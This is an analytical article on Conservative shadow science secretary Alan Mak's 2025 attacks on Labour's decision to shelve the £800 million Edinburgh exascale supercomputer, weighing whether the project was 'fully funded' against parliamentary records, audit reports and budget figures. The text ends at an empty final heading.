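# Alan Mak's criticism of Labour's decision to drop the Edinburgh exascale supercomputer

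## The Edinburgh exascale project and the decision to shelve it

In August 2024 the United Kingdom's new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of spending on research computing that the Conservatives had announced before they lost the July election. The largest item was an £800 million exascale supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh. Alan Mak, a Conservative MP, became his party's spokesman on science and technology that November and repeatedly attacked the decision over the next eight months. Mak said Labour had cancelled a funded project, but ministers replied that the Conservatives had never set the money aside. In June 2025 Labour announced a replacement costing up to £750 million, and Mak claimed credit for the change. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes "protracted arguments" between the two parties about the funding.

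### What the machine was for

An exascale computer can perform at least a billion billion (10^18) calculations a second, or one exaflop/s (1,000 petaflop/s). In August 2024 The Herald counted two fully working exascale machines in the world, both in the United States, and reported speculation that China had one.

Scientists want that speed mostly for simulation. A researcher divides an engine, a stretch of atmosphere or an artery into small cells. The computer solves the equations of physics in each cell, passes the results to the neighbouring cells, and repeats this for the next instant. Smaller cells make the simulation more accurate but need far more arithmetic. Mark Parsons directs EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, and led the exascale project. His standard example is a joint programme with Rolls-Royce to simulate a whole gas turbine while it runs, computing its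 structure, heat, airflow and electromagnetism together. Engineers now work with models of 10 to 100 million cells, but the whole engine needs trillions, according to Parsons (2025) in *National Supercomputing*. The goal is to certify engines by computer. For one physical test, a large bird strike, approval from the US aviation regulator took ten years.

Climate and drug researchers use the same method. EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) also lists heatwaves, flood defences and blood flow through the heart among the uses. Such a machine also suits training large AI models, because graphics processing units (GPUs) can handle many parts of the work at once.

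Britain's national supercomputer at the time was ARCHER2, which EPCC ran at Edinburgh. It had about 4,000 users and ranked 28th in the world, according to the UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023). Its average use since launch was 88%, which in practice is close to full. Access was due to end on 20 November 2026, according to ARCHER2's user documentation (2026).

In October 2023 the University of Edinburgh announced that the new machine would be "50 times faster" than any in the country (*Edinburgh to lead new era of UK supercomputing*). The speed this implies depends on which figure is used for ARCHER2. ARCHER2's own figures put its theoretical peak at an estimated 28 petaflop/s, and 50 times that is 1.4 exaflop/s. On the standard benchmark it sustains only about 20 petaflop/s, which gives a figure of about one exaflop/s. In *The UK Exascale Project Summary*,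 Parsons (2023) used the lower figure and set one sustained exaflop/s as the target. Both figures could describe the same computer, since large machines usually sustain well below their peak.

### The separate pool of AI computing

The £1.3 billion also included money for the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a publicly funded pool of AI computing for researchers. Its first two machines are Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. The UK government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost making British AI supercomputing 30 times more* put Isambard-AI's cost at £225 million and its speed at over 200 petaflop/s, from about 5,000 Nvidia chips. Dawn has just over 1,000 Intel ones. (Isambard-AI also gives the "50 times" claim a short shelf life. Against a 200-petaflop/s machine, one exaflop/s is a fivefold gain.)

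Edinburgh's machine was for science and engineering in general, including AI, while the AIRR was for AI work. Parsons said the government's requirements included support for simulation and AI, and for academic and industrial users, with 20% of the system reserved for industry projects. The design had around 6,000 servers, or nodes, with four GPUs each, for a total of about 24,000 GPUs.

The hardware of the two schemes therefore overlapped a good deal, and much of the difference was in who could use it. Peter Coveney, who runs a computational science centre at University College London, and Roger Highfield of the Science Museum complained in *The UK can't continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing* (2024) that policymakers had kept simulation researchers "at arm's length" from Isambard-AI, although the machine would have served them well. For those researchers, more money for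 the AIRR was a poor substitute for Edinburgh.

### From business case to Budget, 2019–2023

Britain did not join EuroHPC, the European Union's shared supercomputing programme, when it began in 2017. In March 2019 a working group started writing a business case for a British exascale machine, and it finished the first draft that August. A business case is the formal argument for a large public project, which officials have to approve before anyone can commit money to contracts.

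The Future of Compute Review, which Zoubin Ghahramani of Cambridge University and Google led for the government, reported on 6 March 2023. It noted an official ambition to have an exascale system by 2025 but "no funding in place" to build one. The review made separate cases for an exascale machine and for AI computing. It proposed building the exascale machine in two phases, with at least 250 petaflop/s straight away and a full exaflop/s by 2026. The review argued that the first phase would let researchers adapt their software and reduce the government's risk on new technology. As a guide to cost, it cited about $600 million for Frontier, the first American exascale machine, and a €500 million budget for Germany's Jupiter.

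Jeremy Hunt, the Conservative chancellor, took up both proposals in the Spring Budget nine days later. The UK government's *Government commits up to £3.5 billion to future of tech and science* gave a combined figure of around £900 million for the exascale machine and the AIRR. The Budget document made the investment "subject to the usual business case processes". UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes most government research money, was to deliver the machine. UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* later showed that £100 million of the total was for the AIRR, which leaves the £800 million since cited for Edinburgh.

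In October 2023 the government named the University of Edinburgh the "preferred location" for the first phase, according to UKRI's *Preferred location for new supercomputer announced*. Delivery was subject to approval of the full business case, and installation was to start in 2025. In May, EPCC's *UK Exascale comes a big step closer* (2023) had given 2024 as the expected date for an initial system, and Parsons wrote there that the data centre could take it immediately. The first phase had therefore slipped by about a year while the Conservatives were still in office. A £31 million wing of EPCC's computing facility had already been built for the machine under a regional investment deal.

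On 1 November 2023, the opening day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, ministers tripled the AIRR's funding from £100 million to £300 million. Three weeks later, Hunt promised it another £500 million over two years, according to the UK government's *Science, Innovation and Technology backed in Chancellor's 2023 Autumn Statement* (2023). By then, the Conservatives had announced £1.6 billion in all.

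| Commitment | Announced | Amount | Fate in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exascale machine | March 2023 | £800m | Shelved |
| AIRR, first phase | March and November 2023 | £300m | Continued |
| AIRR, expansion | November 2023 | £500m | Shelved |

### August 2024

BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* made the decision public on 2 August 2024. Peter Kyle, the science secretary, had already told those affected. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) said it was taking "difficult and necessary spending decisions" in response to billions of pounds of unfunded commitments, including the shelved plans. The Herald reported that the first £300 million for the AIRR was safe because DSIT had already distributed it.

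Ministers did not rule out a later machine. Computer Weekly's *Labour axes £1.3bn AI funding promised by the Conservatives* reported that DSIT would consider new investment in computing after the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which it had just asked the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford to write. In September UKRI added a line to its web page saying that the exascale project was "paused, not cancelled".

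The university responded mildly in public, saying it was ready to work with the government on "the next phase". Its principal, Peter Mathieson, urgently sought a meeting with Kyle. Within days he had met both Kyle and the Scottish secretary, according to Scottish Financial Review's *Threat to supercomputer a blow for Scots finance* (2024).

Scientists were blunter, though not all of them defended the plan as it stood. John Womersley, a former head of one of the UK's research councils and by then an adviser at Edinburgh, told Times Higher Education that people there "knew this wasn't nailed down" but had thought it would probably go ahead. He said the decision, like Rishi Sunak's cancellation of the northern leg of the HS2 railway, was a sign that the Treasury was in charge. But he warned against putting too much money into the very largest machines. He said that for every problem that needs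 a full exascale computer, ten need a tenth of one and a hundred need a hundredth.

Coveney and Highfield blamed both governments. They wrote that the Conservative plans had been "underfunded" and a "hallucination", and that Labour's decision continued a stop-go policy, while the United States, China, Japan and Germany had spent more than a decade preparing. Their reaction is probably the most useful of the early ones for judging Mak's case, because they badly wanted an exascale machine and still did not think the Conservatives had provided for one.

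Business leaders mostly talked about competition. Sue Daley of the trade body techUK, who had sat on the panel that recommended the machine, said that without quick new proposals Britain would "lose out against our peers". The Scottish entrepreneur Chris van der Kuyl called the decision "idiotic". Sandy Begbie, who ran the industry body Scottish Financial Enterprise, thought the decision could make Edinburgh lose ground to rival financial centres. Begbie said that Scottish financial services could add £4–7 billion to the economy over five years given investment in universities and digital capability, but did not say how much of that depended on the supercomputer.

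A second reason for the decision came out later in August. An unnamed senior government figure told the *Financial Times* that the project made "little strategic sense" because it centred on traditional work such as scientific simulation and neglected AI, *The Herald* reported. Angus Robertson, a Scottish National Party minister in the Scottish government, had first called the decision "bad news" and now told *The Herald* that "Labour don't seem to get how AI works".

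The anonymous criticism fits badly with the specification. The previous government had required a machine that could do both jobs, and 24,000 GPUs is nearly five times the number in Isambard-AI. The official may have meant only that AI should come first when money is short. That view is defensible, since the 2023 review had made its case for AI computing separately. But AI could not replace what Edinburgh had planned. Parsons wrote in EPCC's newsletter (2024) that AI was speeding up many simulations but rarely replacing them entirely, and that the largest scientific calculations were much bigger than those used to train AI models at the time.

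### Griffith, then Mak

The first Conservative attack came from Andrew Griffith, whom Sunak had made shadow science secretary, Kyle's opposition counterpart, after the election. Griffith had been a minister in DSIT from November 2023 until the Conservatives lost power, according to CSaP's *Andrew Griffith*. In Holyrood's *Scottish supercomputer project hit by £1.3bn UK Government budget cut* he called the decision "a terrible blow to the UK tech sector" and predicted cuts to university research. He also rejected the word "unfunded". Later that month he wrote on ConservativeHome, a website for party members, that dropping the £1.3 billion was arguably Labour's "greatest self-harm" to the country's economic future, and that the health service in England spends that sum in three days.

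Times Higher Education's *Badenoch appoints Alan Mak as shadow science secretary* (2024) reported that Mak took over the post on 5 November 2024, when the new Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, chose her front bench. He had been MP for Havant since 2015, and had served as a Treasury minister for two months in 2022 and as a junior business minister from March to July 2024. He had never served in DSIT and did not hold ministerial office at any point in 2023, when the Conservatives announced the machine and chose its site.

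TheyWorkForYou lists Mak as shadow science secretary until 22 July 2025. Badenoch reshuffled her team that day and gave the post to Julia Lopez, according to Wikipedia's *2025 British shadow cabinet reshuffle*. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2025) records the Speaker of the Commons welcoming Lopez to the role on 10 September. Kyle had also left DSIT by then, and the government merged the department with the business department in July 2026, as Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026) reported.

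Three weeks into the job, Mak set out his aims on ConservativeHome and accused Labour of "high taxes, more regulation and less investment". He criticised Labour over National Insurance, AI regulation and trade unions, but did not yet mention the Edinburgh supercomputer.

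## Mak's case against the cancellation, January to May 2025

By January 2025 Mak was regularly criticising Labour over the Edinburgh supercomputer. He raised it in at least five speeches and articles before the end of May, saying that Labour had "cut", "axed" or "cancelled" it. He argued that other countries were buying such machines and that British scientists and technology companies would fall behind without one.

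### The exchange over Clifford's report

On 13 January 2025, five months after shelving the Conservative schemes, the government published Matt Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan and accepted all 50 of its recommendations. Kyle told the Commons that Britain would expand its publicly controlled AI computing at least twentyfold by 2030, and the government also promised a new supercomputer. Mak now had to respond to Labour's own plans for computing.

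Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) records Mak as saying that one of Labour's first acts in office had been to cut £1.3 billion from the exascale machine and the AIRR. He added that Clifford had said in his report that both deserved support, and asked why Kyle had not stood up to the chancellor, Rachel Reeves. Mak also said that the new plan had target dates but no new money, and asked which existing projects would lose funding to pay for it.

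Mak was right about Clifford and the AIRR. In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), Clifford recommended expanding it at least twentyfold by 2030, starting within six months, so that researchers could train several AI models a year on it. (He thought this would cost much less than 20 times as much, because hardware keeps improving.)

Mak could fairly say that Clifford wanted Britain to have exascale computing, but he could not cite Clifford as having examined the Edinburgh project or its £800 million price. Clifford wrote that his review "has not considered" the need for computing outside AI, but that there was "already a well-established case" for it, including for an exascale machine, and that the government should settle the matter as soon as possible. He also named Edinburgh, Bristol and Cambridge as universities whose expertise the government should use.

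Mak could have used more of this passage. Clifford also wrote that these general-purpose systems would play "a crucial role in supporting AI science and research", which is further evidence against the anonymous official's complaint that the Edinburgh project neglected AI.

Mak's complaint about money was fair at the time. Kyle's opening statement (Parallel Parliament, 2025) gave no figure for public spending on the twentyfold expansion. Its large figures, £14 billion that week and more than £25 billion since the election, were for investment the government said it had attracted. Tracy Gilbert, a Labour MP for Edinburgh, asked Kyle to bring forward an exascale computer in the city within six months. She accepted that the government had needed to "cancel" unfunded projects, using the same word as Mak. Kyle promised her a computing strategy in the spring and said anything he announced would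 be fully costed and funded, but he did not promise a machine.

Mak also called the plan "drenched in Labour gobbledegook", picking out phrases such as "mission delivery boards", "sector champions" and "local trusted intermediaries". Kyle replied that the report was Clifford's, not Labour's, and that Mak would not attack it if he respected its author. Kyle was right about the authorship, since all three phrases are in Clifford's numbered recommendations. Mak had some excuse, because "missions" was the government's own term for its priorities and Clifford had written partly to fit them. But Mak had cited the report in support of the supercomputer moments before dismissing it as jargon, which made it easy for Kyle to avoid the question about the chancellor. Kyle said the money for the supercomputer had never existed, and he kept to that answer from then on.

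### One complaint among many

The next day, 14 January, the London business newspaper City AM published Mak's article *Labour is squandering Britain's lead on the AI revolution*. He repeated the £1.3 billion figure and described the exascale machine and the AIRR as projects that "worked to maintain our country's competitive edge", although nobody had built the exascale machine. Most of the article was about other policies. Mak attacked the rise in employers' National Insurance, a payroll tax, which he said would cost £900 a year per worker. He also praised the Conservatives for staying out of the European Union's AI Act and said regulation should be a last resort.

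In February Mak turned these complaints into a list. Alan Mak's website reports that he accused Labour of "eight acts of harm" to science and technology in its first eight months, during a debate on the Data (Use and Access) Bill. He probably did so at the bill's second reading, its first full debate in the Commons, which UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025) dates to 12 February. That was in Labour's eighth month in office. The supercomputer came fourth on the list and the £500 million for the AIRR sixth, so the August decision supplied two of the eight harms. The others were:

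- the National Insurance rise
- the loss of a £450 million investment by the drug company AstraZeneca
- an AI plan with no new funding but two new quangos (public bodies that work at arm's length from ministers)
- the prime minister's absence from an international AI summit
- the end of a Conservative plan for a National Maths Academy
- alignment with the EU on AI and copyright

Mak raised the Edinburgh supercomputer again at science questions in the Commons on 14 May. According to Parallel Parliament, he said that Labour had "cancelled Britain's new national supercomputer" and that this was damaging research and economic growth. He called the project "fully funded", which Kyle again denied, and said the university was warning of a "disaster" unless ministers reversed the decision. In a second question, Mak said that the United States, Germany and Japan were increasing their investment in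 technology, and that Reeves would cut the science department's budget in real terms the following month. Kyle again promised a funded computing strategy.

Mak made his most specific demand in his second City AM article, *London needs the Conservatives to restore its tech crown*, dated 27 May. He was replying to a City AM report that Paris had overtaken London as a technology centre. He called the decision on Edinburgh a "strategic misstep" and said the Spending Review in June "must immediately reinstate funding", which he described as "the bare minimum required to remain competitive". He also asked for help for companies hit by the National Insurance rise, and for a law making regulators weigh the benefits of new technology against its risks.

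The supercomputer gave Mak a concrete example for this wider attack, because he could name a university, a sum and a date. Most of his other complaints were about taxes, public bodies and regulation, where the harm to technology is indirect and slow to appear. Supporting £800 million of public spending was awkward for someone who wanted lower taxes and a smaller state, though the two positions are compatible, since many people who distrust government in general still want it to pay for research facilities. Mak did not say in either article, or in his Commons questions, what he would tax or cut to pay for the machine. On his account he did not need to, because the Conservatives had already provided the money.

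### The argument and its premises

Mak never set out his reasoning in order. Put together from the five statements, it runs roughly like this:

1. Researchers and leading AI companies need very powerful computers, and the state has to pay for some of them.
2. The Conservatives had already paid for one at Edinburgh.
3. Rival countries are investing more in such machines.
4. Cancelling the project therefore damages British research and growth, and the government should restore it.

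There is good evidence that academic researchers need state-funded computing. ARCHER2 was close to full, and universities cannot buy machines of this size from their own budgets. Mak mentioned drug discovery and advanced manufacturing, both good examples of what the Edinburgh machine was for.

The case is weaker for AI companies. Clifford expected state-controlled computing to be "almost certainly" the smallest part of what Britain would use for AI, with private data centres and foreign partners providing the rest. The share of the Edinburgh system reserved for industry was for all kinds of industrial research, but Mak still tended to present the machine as AI infrastructure. In his May article he wrote that withdrawing the money had weakened Britain's ability to "develop next-generation AI". In a written answer of July 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *University of Edinburgh* (2025),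 the science minister, Patrick Vallance, pointed out that exascale computing "is not necessarily for AI and has many other uses". Mak would probably have had a stronger case if he had focused on engines and climate models, though these were less topical in early 2025.

Mak's other two claims, that scientists need an exascale computer and that rivals are ahead, support building one whether or not it was already paid for. But his accusation that Labour took away something the country already had depends on the machine having been paid for. If it wasn't, Labour made a choice about priorities when it declined to find £800 million for a worthwhile project, and it can point to hospitals or schools that wanted the same money.

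Mak did not estimate the damage to growth, which would have been difficult because the benefits of basic research arrive late and in unexpected fields. Others shared his general view, including David Ferguson, head of data at the Scottish technology trade body ScotlandIS, who had told a conference in September 2024 that losing the project would have a "knock-on effect right across the technology sector" (Villegas, 2025, *Funding for Edinburgh's supercomputer 'never existed', says technology secretary*).

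### Were rivals pulling ahead?

Counting exascale machines is the easiest way to check Mak's comparison with the United States, Germany and Japan. TOP500 ranks the world's fastest supercomputers by their performance on a standard benchmark and updates its list twice a year.

When Mak spoke in May 2025, the latest TOP500 list was from November 2024. TOP500's *Highlights* (2024) lists three exascale systems, El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, all in US government laboratories. El Capitan had newly taken first place, at 1.742 exaflop/s. The United States had only two exascale systems when Britain shelved plans for its first in August 2024.

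Germany had no exascale system in May, but its JUPITER system reached 1.000 exaflop/s on the list published six months later. It was the fourth exascale machine in the ranking and the first outside the United States, according to TOP500's *November 2025* (2025). Japan still had none on that benchmark. TOP500's *El Capitan retains #1 as JUPITER becomes Europe's first exascale system* credits a Japanese machine owned by SoftBank with 3.3 exaflop/s, but on a separate test that allows the less precise arithmetic common in AI. By June 2026 the main list had five exascale systems, according to Tarre's *HPE takes six of top 10 spots in supercomputer ranking* (2026).

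| Country | Exascale machines, November 2024 | Exascale machines, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | 3 |
| Germany | 0 | 1 |
| Japan | 0 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 |

The count supports Mak's claim about the United States and, although he spoke a little early, Germany; it does not support his claim about Japan. It is also an imperfect test, because he said these countries were increasing their investment, and governments commit the money for a supercomputer years before it is switched on. Germany had set a budget for JUPITER by March 2023, so the machine is better evidence of steady planning than of a spending rise in 2025.

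JUPITER is also awkward for Mak because it belongs to EuroHPC, the EU programme that Britain stayed out of under the Conservatives. In his May article, Mak listed the EU among the rivals "pouring billions" into AI research, supercomputers and talent, but he did not mention that Britain had passed up a share in the EU's supercomputers. Clifford advised the government to take an active part in EuroHPC.

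Britain had a powerful AI supercomputer in Isambard-AI, which ranked 11th in the world in 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI is 11th fastest supercomputer in the world*. But the country had fallen behind in the large general-purpose machines that simulation needs. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending, concluded in 2026 that British supercomputers had "lagged behind those available to researchers in other countries", Computer Weekly reported. The auditors blamed delays in replacing ARCHER2 and the lack, until recently, of an overall plan for doing so. This supports Mak's worry about research capacity, but the lack of a plan was an old problem that developed mostly while the Conservatives were in office.

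### The "disaster" and the department's budget

When Mak claimed on 14 May that the university foresaw a disaster, he named no speaker, date or document, and Villegas repeated his sentence without adding any. The university's public response in August 2024 had been much milder, although DCD's *University of Edinburgh's vice chancellor lobbies politicians to restore exascale supercomputer funding* describes Mathieson's efforts to get the money back.

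Parsons came closest to Mak's version in a talk on 29 May, two weeks after Mak spoke. He warned of a "high risk" that Britain would have no national supercomputing service after ARCHER2's planned closure in November 2026. Researchers who depend on the service might reasonably call that a "disaster". But Parsons was describing a gap between national machines, which a successor well short of exascale could also fill. The word "disaster" is best treated as Mak's account of the university's view.

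Mak also gave no figure for his forecast of a real-terms cut, meaning a budget that grows more slowly than prices. He had some reason for pessimism, since the government had just confirmed a £300 million cut to UKRI's budget for 2025–26, as Villegas noted. The government later promised £1 billion to expand AI computing and up to £750 million for Edinburgh, but this does not prove him wrong, because he was talking about the department's whole budget, which could still fall in real terms.

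## Was the Edinburgh supercomputer fully funded?

Mak's answer was yes. In the Commons on 14 May 2025 he called the project "fully funded" twice, the second time adding that Kyle knew it, as Parallel Parliament records. Kyle replied that the money "never existed", because the Treasury had not committed it. Mak did not explain what he meant by "funded". In British government the word can describe at least four situations:

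- The chancellor has announced a sum in a Budget.
- Ministers have made the project a priority within an existing budget, so other spending has to give way unless that budget grows.
- The Treasury has given the department money specifically for the project, for particular years.
- Officials have approved the business case and signed a contract with a supplier.

Both parties agree that Hunt announced the money, but they dispute whether a firmer commitment followed. "I today commit around £900 million of funding," he said in his March 2023 Budget speech, and Computing reported in *UK pledges £900 million towards exascale supercomputer* that the government had "allocated" it.

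### Griffith's explanation

Mak did not say in May where the money would come from, but his predecessor, Griffith, had done so eight months earlier. In a Commons debate on 2 September 2024, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Technology in Public Services* (2024), Griffith called the project "fully costed". Kyle asked whether it was also fully funded, and Griffith said yes. He explained that UKRI would have paid for it. UKRI received nearly £9 billion a year, and the Conservative manifesto had promised to raise public research spending by a further 10% over the Parliament. He added that Kyle's predecessor, Michelle Donelan, had written to UKRI's chief executive to say the machine was a priority.

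This argument is stronger than the phrase "fully funded" suggests. UKRI receives much of the public money for British science as a general budget, which it divides among grants, universities and facilities. Spread over five years, roughly the working life of a supercomputer, £800 million is £160 million a year, or less than 2% of what UKRI receives. If UKRI was going to pay for that from its own budget, the project did not need a separate Treasury allocation.

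Donelan was also entitled to steer UKRI towards the machine. By convention, under the Haldane principle, ministers set the overall research budget and experts assess and choose individual projects. But ministers "have a legitimate role" in decisions on large research facilities, according to the National Audit Office's *DSIT’s investment in research infrastructure* (2026).

Griffith had made two weaker points in August 2024. He wrote on X that the exascale machine had benefited from the rise in public research spending to £20 billion for 2024–25, The Herald reported. He also told BBC News that, when the election was called, officials expected the department to underspend its budget that year. But that financial year ended in March 2025, and UKRI could not simply have saved a surplus for later. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Investment in research infrastructure* (2026), Emran Mian, DSIT's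 most senior official, said that until the latest Spending Review the department had been unable to let UKRI move even 1.5% of its budget between years.

In the September debate, Kyle asked how a promise in the March 2023 Budget could depend on a manifesto that nobody had yet written. Griffith replied that the three-yearly spending review "had not fully happened", and that governments also make "forward-looking commitments and declarations of intent". The Conservatives had probably made a declaration of this kind, which is much less than full funding.

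### Kyle's reply

Kyle gave his longest answer on 5 November 2024, the day Mak took over from Griffith. According to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's transcript, *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024), committee member Lord Wei asked whether the government would replace the project, "leaving aside the politics" of whether the Conservatives had funded it. Kyle addressed the funding anyway, saying nobody had been able to show him "a single piece of paper with DSIT written on the top" confirming it.

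He said this had left him with three choices. He could cut £800 million from the rest of his budget, or £1.3 billion to save the AIRR expansion as well. He could carry on with "smoke and mirrors", talking about the project without admitting there was no money. Or he could try to find more money. He complained that he was now apologising to people who had believed a promise his government had never made.

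In the Commons the following May, Kyle focused more on the Treasury, saying that "not a single letter" had gone from it to his department. This is the strongest part of his case, because neither Griffith in September nor Mak in May claimed that the Treasury had sent one, and without it a new secretary of state would have had to take the money from something else.

Kyle's evidence to the Lords was less careful. Griffith had told him about Donelan's letter two months earlier, and a letter from the secretary of state would presumably have had DSIT at the top. The letter may have named a priority without confirming any money, which would make Kyle's statement accurate, but he did not mention the letter. The Treasury letter he spoke of in May is a different document, and Donelan could have written to UKRI even if the Treasury never wrote to DSIT.

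Kyle's first option, cutting other parts of his budget, is roughly what Griffith's plan required if UKRI's income did not grow. Kyle had reasons to reject it, but he could have paid for the machine at the expense of other research. He also told the Lords that the project was "uncosted", which is hard to defend because it had an £800 million price and a design for about 24,000 GPUs, though only a tender would have fixed the final cost.

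### What ministers wrote before and after the election

Written answers to MPs are useful evidence because several date from before the dispute, when Conservative ministers had good reason to mention any money they had secured.

On the day of the March 2023 Budget, an MP asked which department's budget the £900 million would come from. George Freeman, then the science minister, replied a week later without naming one, saying that the investment was subject to business case approval and that details would follow (Parallel Parliament's *ICT* (2023)). The next day, asked which of the new science spending UKRI would distribute, he referred only to "a range of funding mechanisms", according to Parallel Parliament's *Science* (2023). Ministers may not have decided by then that UKRI would pay.

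By October 2023 they had at least decided that UKRI would deliver the machine, which fits Griffith's account. UKRI's announcement could be quoted in support of either side, because Donelan called the machine a "UK Government funded exascale computer" while UKRI made delivery subject to approval of the full business case. Edinburgh applied for a grant the same month, according to a timeline that Parsons presented in 2025. His timeline lists no grant award before the project was shelved in August 2024.

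Griffith, then a DSIT minister, gave the answer that most damages the Conservative case. An MP had asked what proportion of the £900 million the government had allocated. Parallel Parliament's *ICT* (2024) records his reply of 15 March 2024 that the government had "committed" the £900 million and was investing £300 million in the AIRR. He gave no figure for the exascale machine and said further details would follow "in due course". A second Conservative answer, which Parallel Parliament reproduces without a date, also included no figure and deferred further details until after procurement decisions.

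If UKRI had set money aside for the machine, Griffith had an obvious opportunity to say so. Ministers sometimes keep a budget quiet before a tender so that suppliers do not bid up to it, but that is a weak excuse here because the £900 million total was already public.

On 29 April 2024 Saqib Bhatti, another DSIT minister, answered a question about progress at Edinburgh by saying the government was carrying out "market engagement to inform the delivery approach", according to Parallel Parliament. Market engagement means talking to possible suppliers, usually before inviting bids. Sunak called the election less than four weeks later. Bhatti's answer is difficult to reconcile with Griffith's statement in September that "equipment was being procured", unless Griffith meant these preparations.

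Labour's first answer did not mention missing money. On 25 July 2024 Feryal Clark, a junior minister at DSIT, said that the programme "remains subject to HMG business case approvals", according to Parallel Parliament. Eight days later, news broke that the government had shelved the project, and DSIT said that the Conservatives had allocated no new funding for it, according to City A.M.'s *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite*. By 17 September Clark was giving the same explanation. She wrote that Hunt had announced the project in his Budget, "but no new funding was allocated for it" (Parallel Parliament). An MP had asked her whether the department had estimated the machine's costs and benefits, but she did not answer that question.

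Clark's July answer supports what Kyle said about approval, but not his claim that the programme "did not exist". Officials had been working on it for years, and in September 2024 UKRI called it "paused, not cancelled", which suggests that it did exist.

The National Audit Office's March 2026 report, the most independent account of what happened, describes two attempts to get an exascale machine. In the first, UKRI and DSIT's predecessor department commissioned a business case but did not approve it. After the 2023 review, DSIT and UKRI developed another proposal, which the auditors say "was cancelled in 2024 because of short-term affordability challenges". They do not record any approval of this second proposal. They also conclude that it was 2025 before the government funded the big improvement in computing that reviewers had been recommending since 2020.

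That conclusion is hard to reconcile with "fully funded". But the auditors treat the second proposal as real and use the same word as Mak for what happened to it. On this evidence, the project was a ministerial priority without business case approval or any known Treasury allocation.

### The money fell in years without a budget

Part of the confusion arises because most of the £800 million would have fallen due in years for which departments did not yet have budgets. The 2021 Spending Review set budgets only for the financial years 2022–23 to 2024–25, which ended on 31 March 2025. UKRI intended to have the first part of the machine installed in 2025, and EPCC had expected the full system by 2026. Reeves set the budgets for 2025–26 in October 2024 and those for later years in June 2025.

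This makes the absence of a Treasury letter less striking than Kyle suggested. In the summer of 2024 few projects had a firm Treasury allocation for 2025–26, so by his standard much of what the government planned to build was unfunded. But the lack of firm allocations weakens Mak's claim more than Kyle's, because a "fully funded" machine needs money in the years when payments are due.

UKRI had anticipated the funding problem. An early, undated version of its position on large computers describes work on an exascale business case to prepare for "opportunities beyond the current spending review period". In a later version, UKRI wrote that projects would proceed only "once funding has been identified" and its executive committee and the government had approved them.

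The Treasury can promise money beyond the current spending review period, but rarely does. In July 2025 it approved at least £287 million over ten years for the National Quantum Computing Centre, and the National Audit Office counted only one other DSIT programme with a budget extending beyond that period. Mian told the Public Accounts Committee that a separate promise to buy a quantum computer in the next period had needed "explicit Treasury agreement". The Conservatives could have sought such an agreement for Edinburgh, but Griffith did not claim that they had obtained one, and he described the machine as a project "the Treasury never loved".

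The budget calendar also does not explain the lack of early money. The government had promised in the Budget document "initial investments starting this year", meaning 2023, and EPCC had expected an initial system in 2024. The Treasury had already set budgets covering both dates. Yet when Griffith answered the question about allocation in March 2024, the only investment he could point to was in the AIRR.

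### Who would have paid?

Clark's statement that the Conservatives allocated no new funding is compatible with Griffith's that UKRI would have paid, because Griffith said only that UKRI had enough money, not that the money was new. The source of the money matters a lot to other scientists, though. Taxpayers or other departments would have borne the cost of an extra £800 million from the Treasury, but other research would have lost £800 million if UKRI had paid from a budget that was not growing.

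How much harm this would have done depends on which part of UKRI's budget had to supply the money. The table compares Griffith's figure of £160 million a year with the National Audit Office's figures for UKRI's spending in 2024–25. Spreading the cost evenly is only an illustration, since a buyer pays for much of the hardware early.

| UKRI spending, 2024–25 | Amount | £160m as a share |
|---|---|---|
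| Everything | nearly £9bn | about 2% |
| All research infrastructure | £1,171m | 14% |
| Infrastructure Fund, for large new facilities | £248m | 65% |
| Digital research infrastructure | £48m | 333% |

Griffith was right that an organisation of UKRI's size could afford the machine. But the budget line for computers was too small to cover it, and paying for it from the much larger fund for new facilities would have left little there for anything else. UKRI would have had to take money from research grants or other programmes, and Griffith did not say which in the debate.

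UKRI was also short of money at the time. The auditors found that from November 2023 it stopped the manager of its Infrastructure Fund from moving spending between years, because it expected to exceed its overall budget. At the Public Accounts Committee, the chairman suspected that the supercomputer was among the projects UKRI had put on hold after overspending in 2023–24. Ian Chapman, UKRI's chief executive, did not address the overspending directly, but said UKRI had written a business case and there "just was not enough fiscal headroom" to go ahead. This suggests that UKRI did not have £800 million available, but it is not conclusive, because Chapman only joined in August 2025 and did not say which government he meant.

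Later events give some idea of the choices UKRI would have faced. In December 2025 it dropped four projects it had already approved and announced, including a detector upgrade at the CERN particle physics laboratory and a national centre for mass spectrometry, a technique for identifying molecules. It did so partly because the Infrastructure Fund's budget for the next four years, an average of £265 million a year, was too small to cover everything UKRI had approved. The Edinburgh machine would have cost as much as three years of that fund. Even if it had been on UKRI's list of priorities and approved, it could still have been dropped, as those four projects were.

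Growth in the research budget might have softened the effect. But if the Conservatives' promised 10% rise was in cash, inflation of 2% a year would have cancelled it out over a five-year Parliament. Kyle told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that Labour's October 2024 Budget had raised DSIT's research budget by 8.5% in real terms. Part of DSIT's settlement was reserved for Horizon Europe, the EU research programme, according to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024). Because that Budget came after the decision on Edinburgh, it does not show that Kyle had spare money in August, but it does mean that the absence of an Edinburgh machine from his plans by November was partly due to Labour's priorities.

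Coveney and Highfield blamed both parties, and wrote that it was "unclear where all the money was coming from" when the Conservatives announced the £900 million. They had already criticised the Conservative government in the Times Higher Education article *The UK’s lack of long-term vision on supercomputing does not compute*, which argued that the case for a British exascale machine had been overwhelming for a dozen years. They called the plans "underfunded", which is probably more accurate than either "fully funded" or "did not exist".

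### The papers that would settle it

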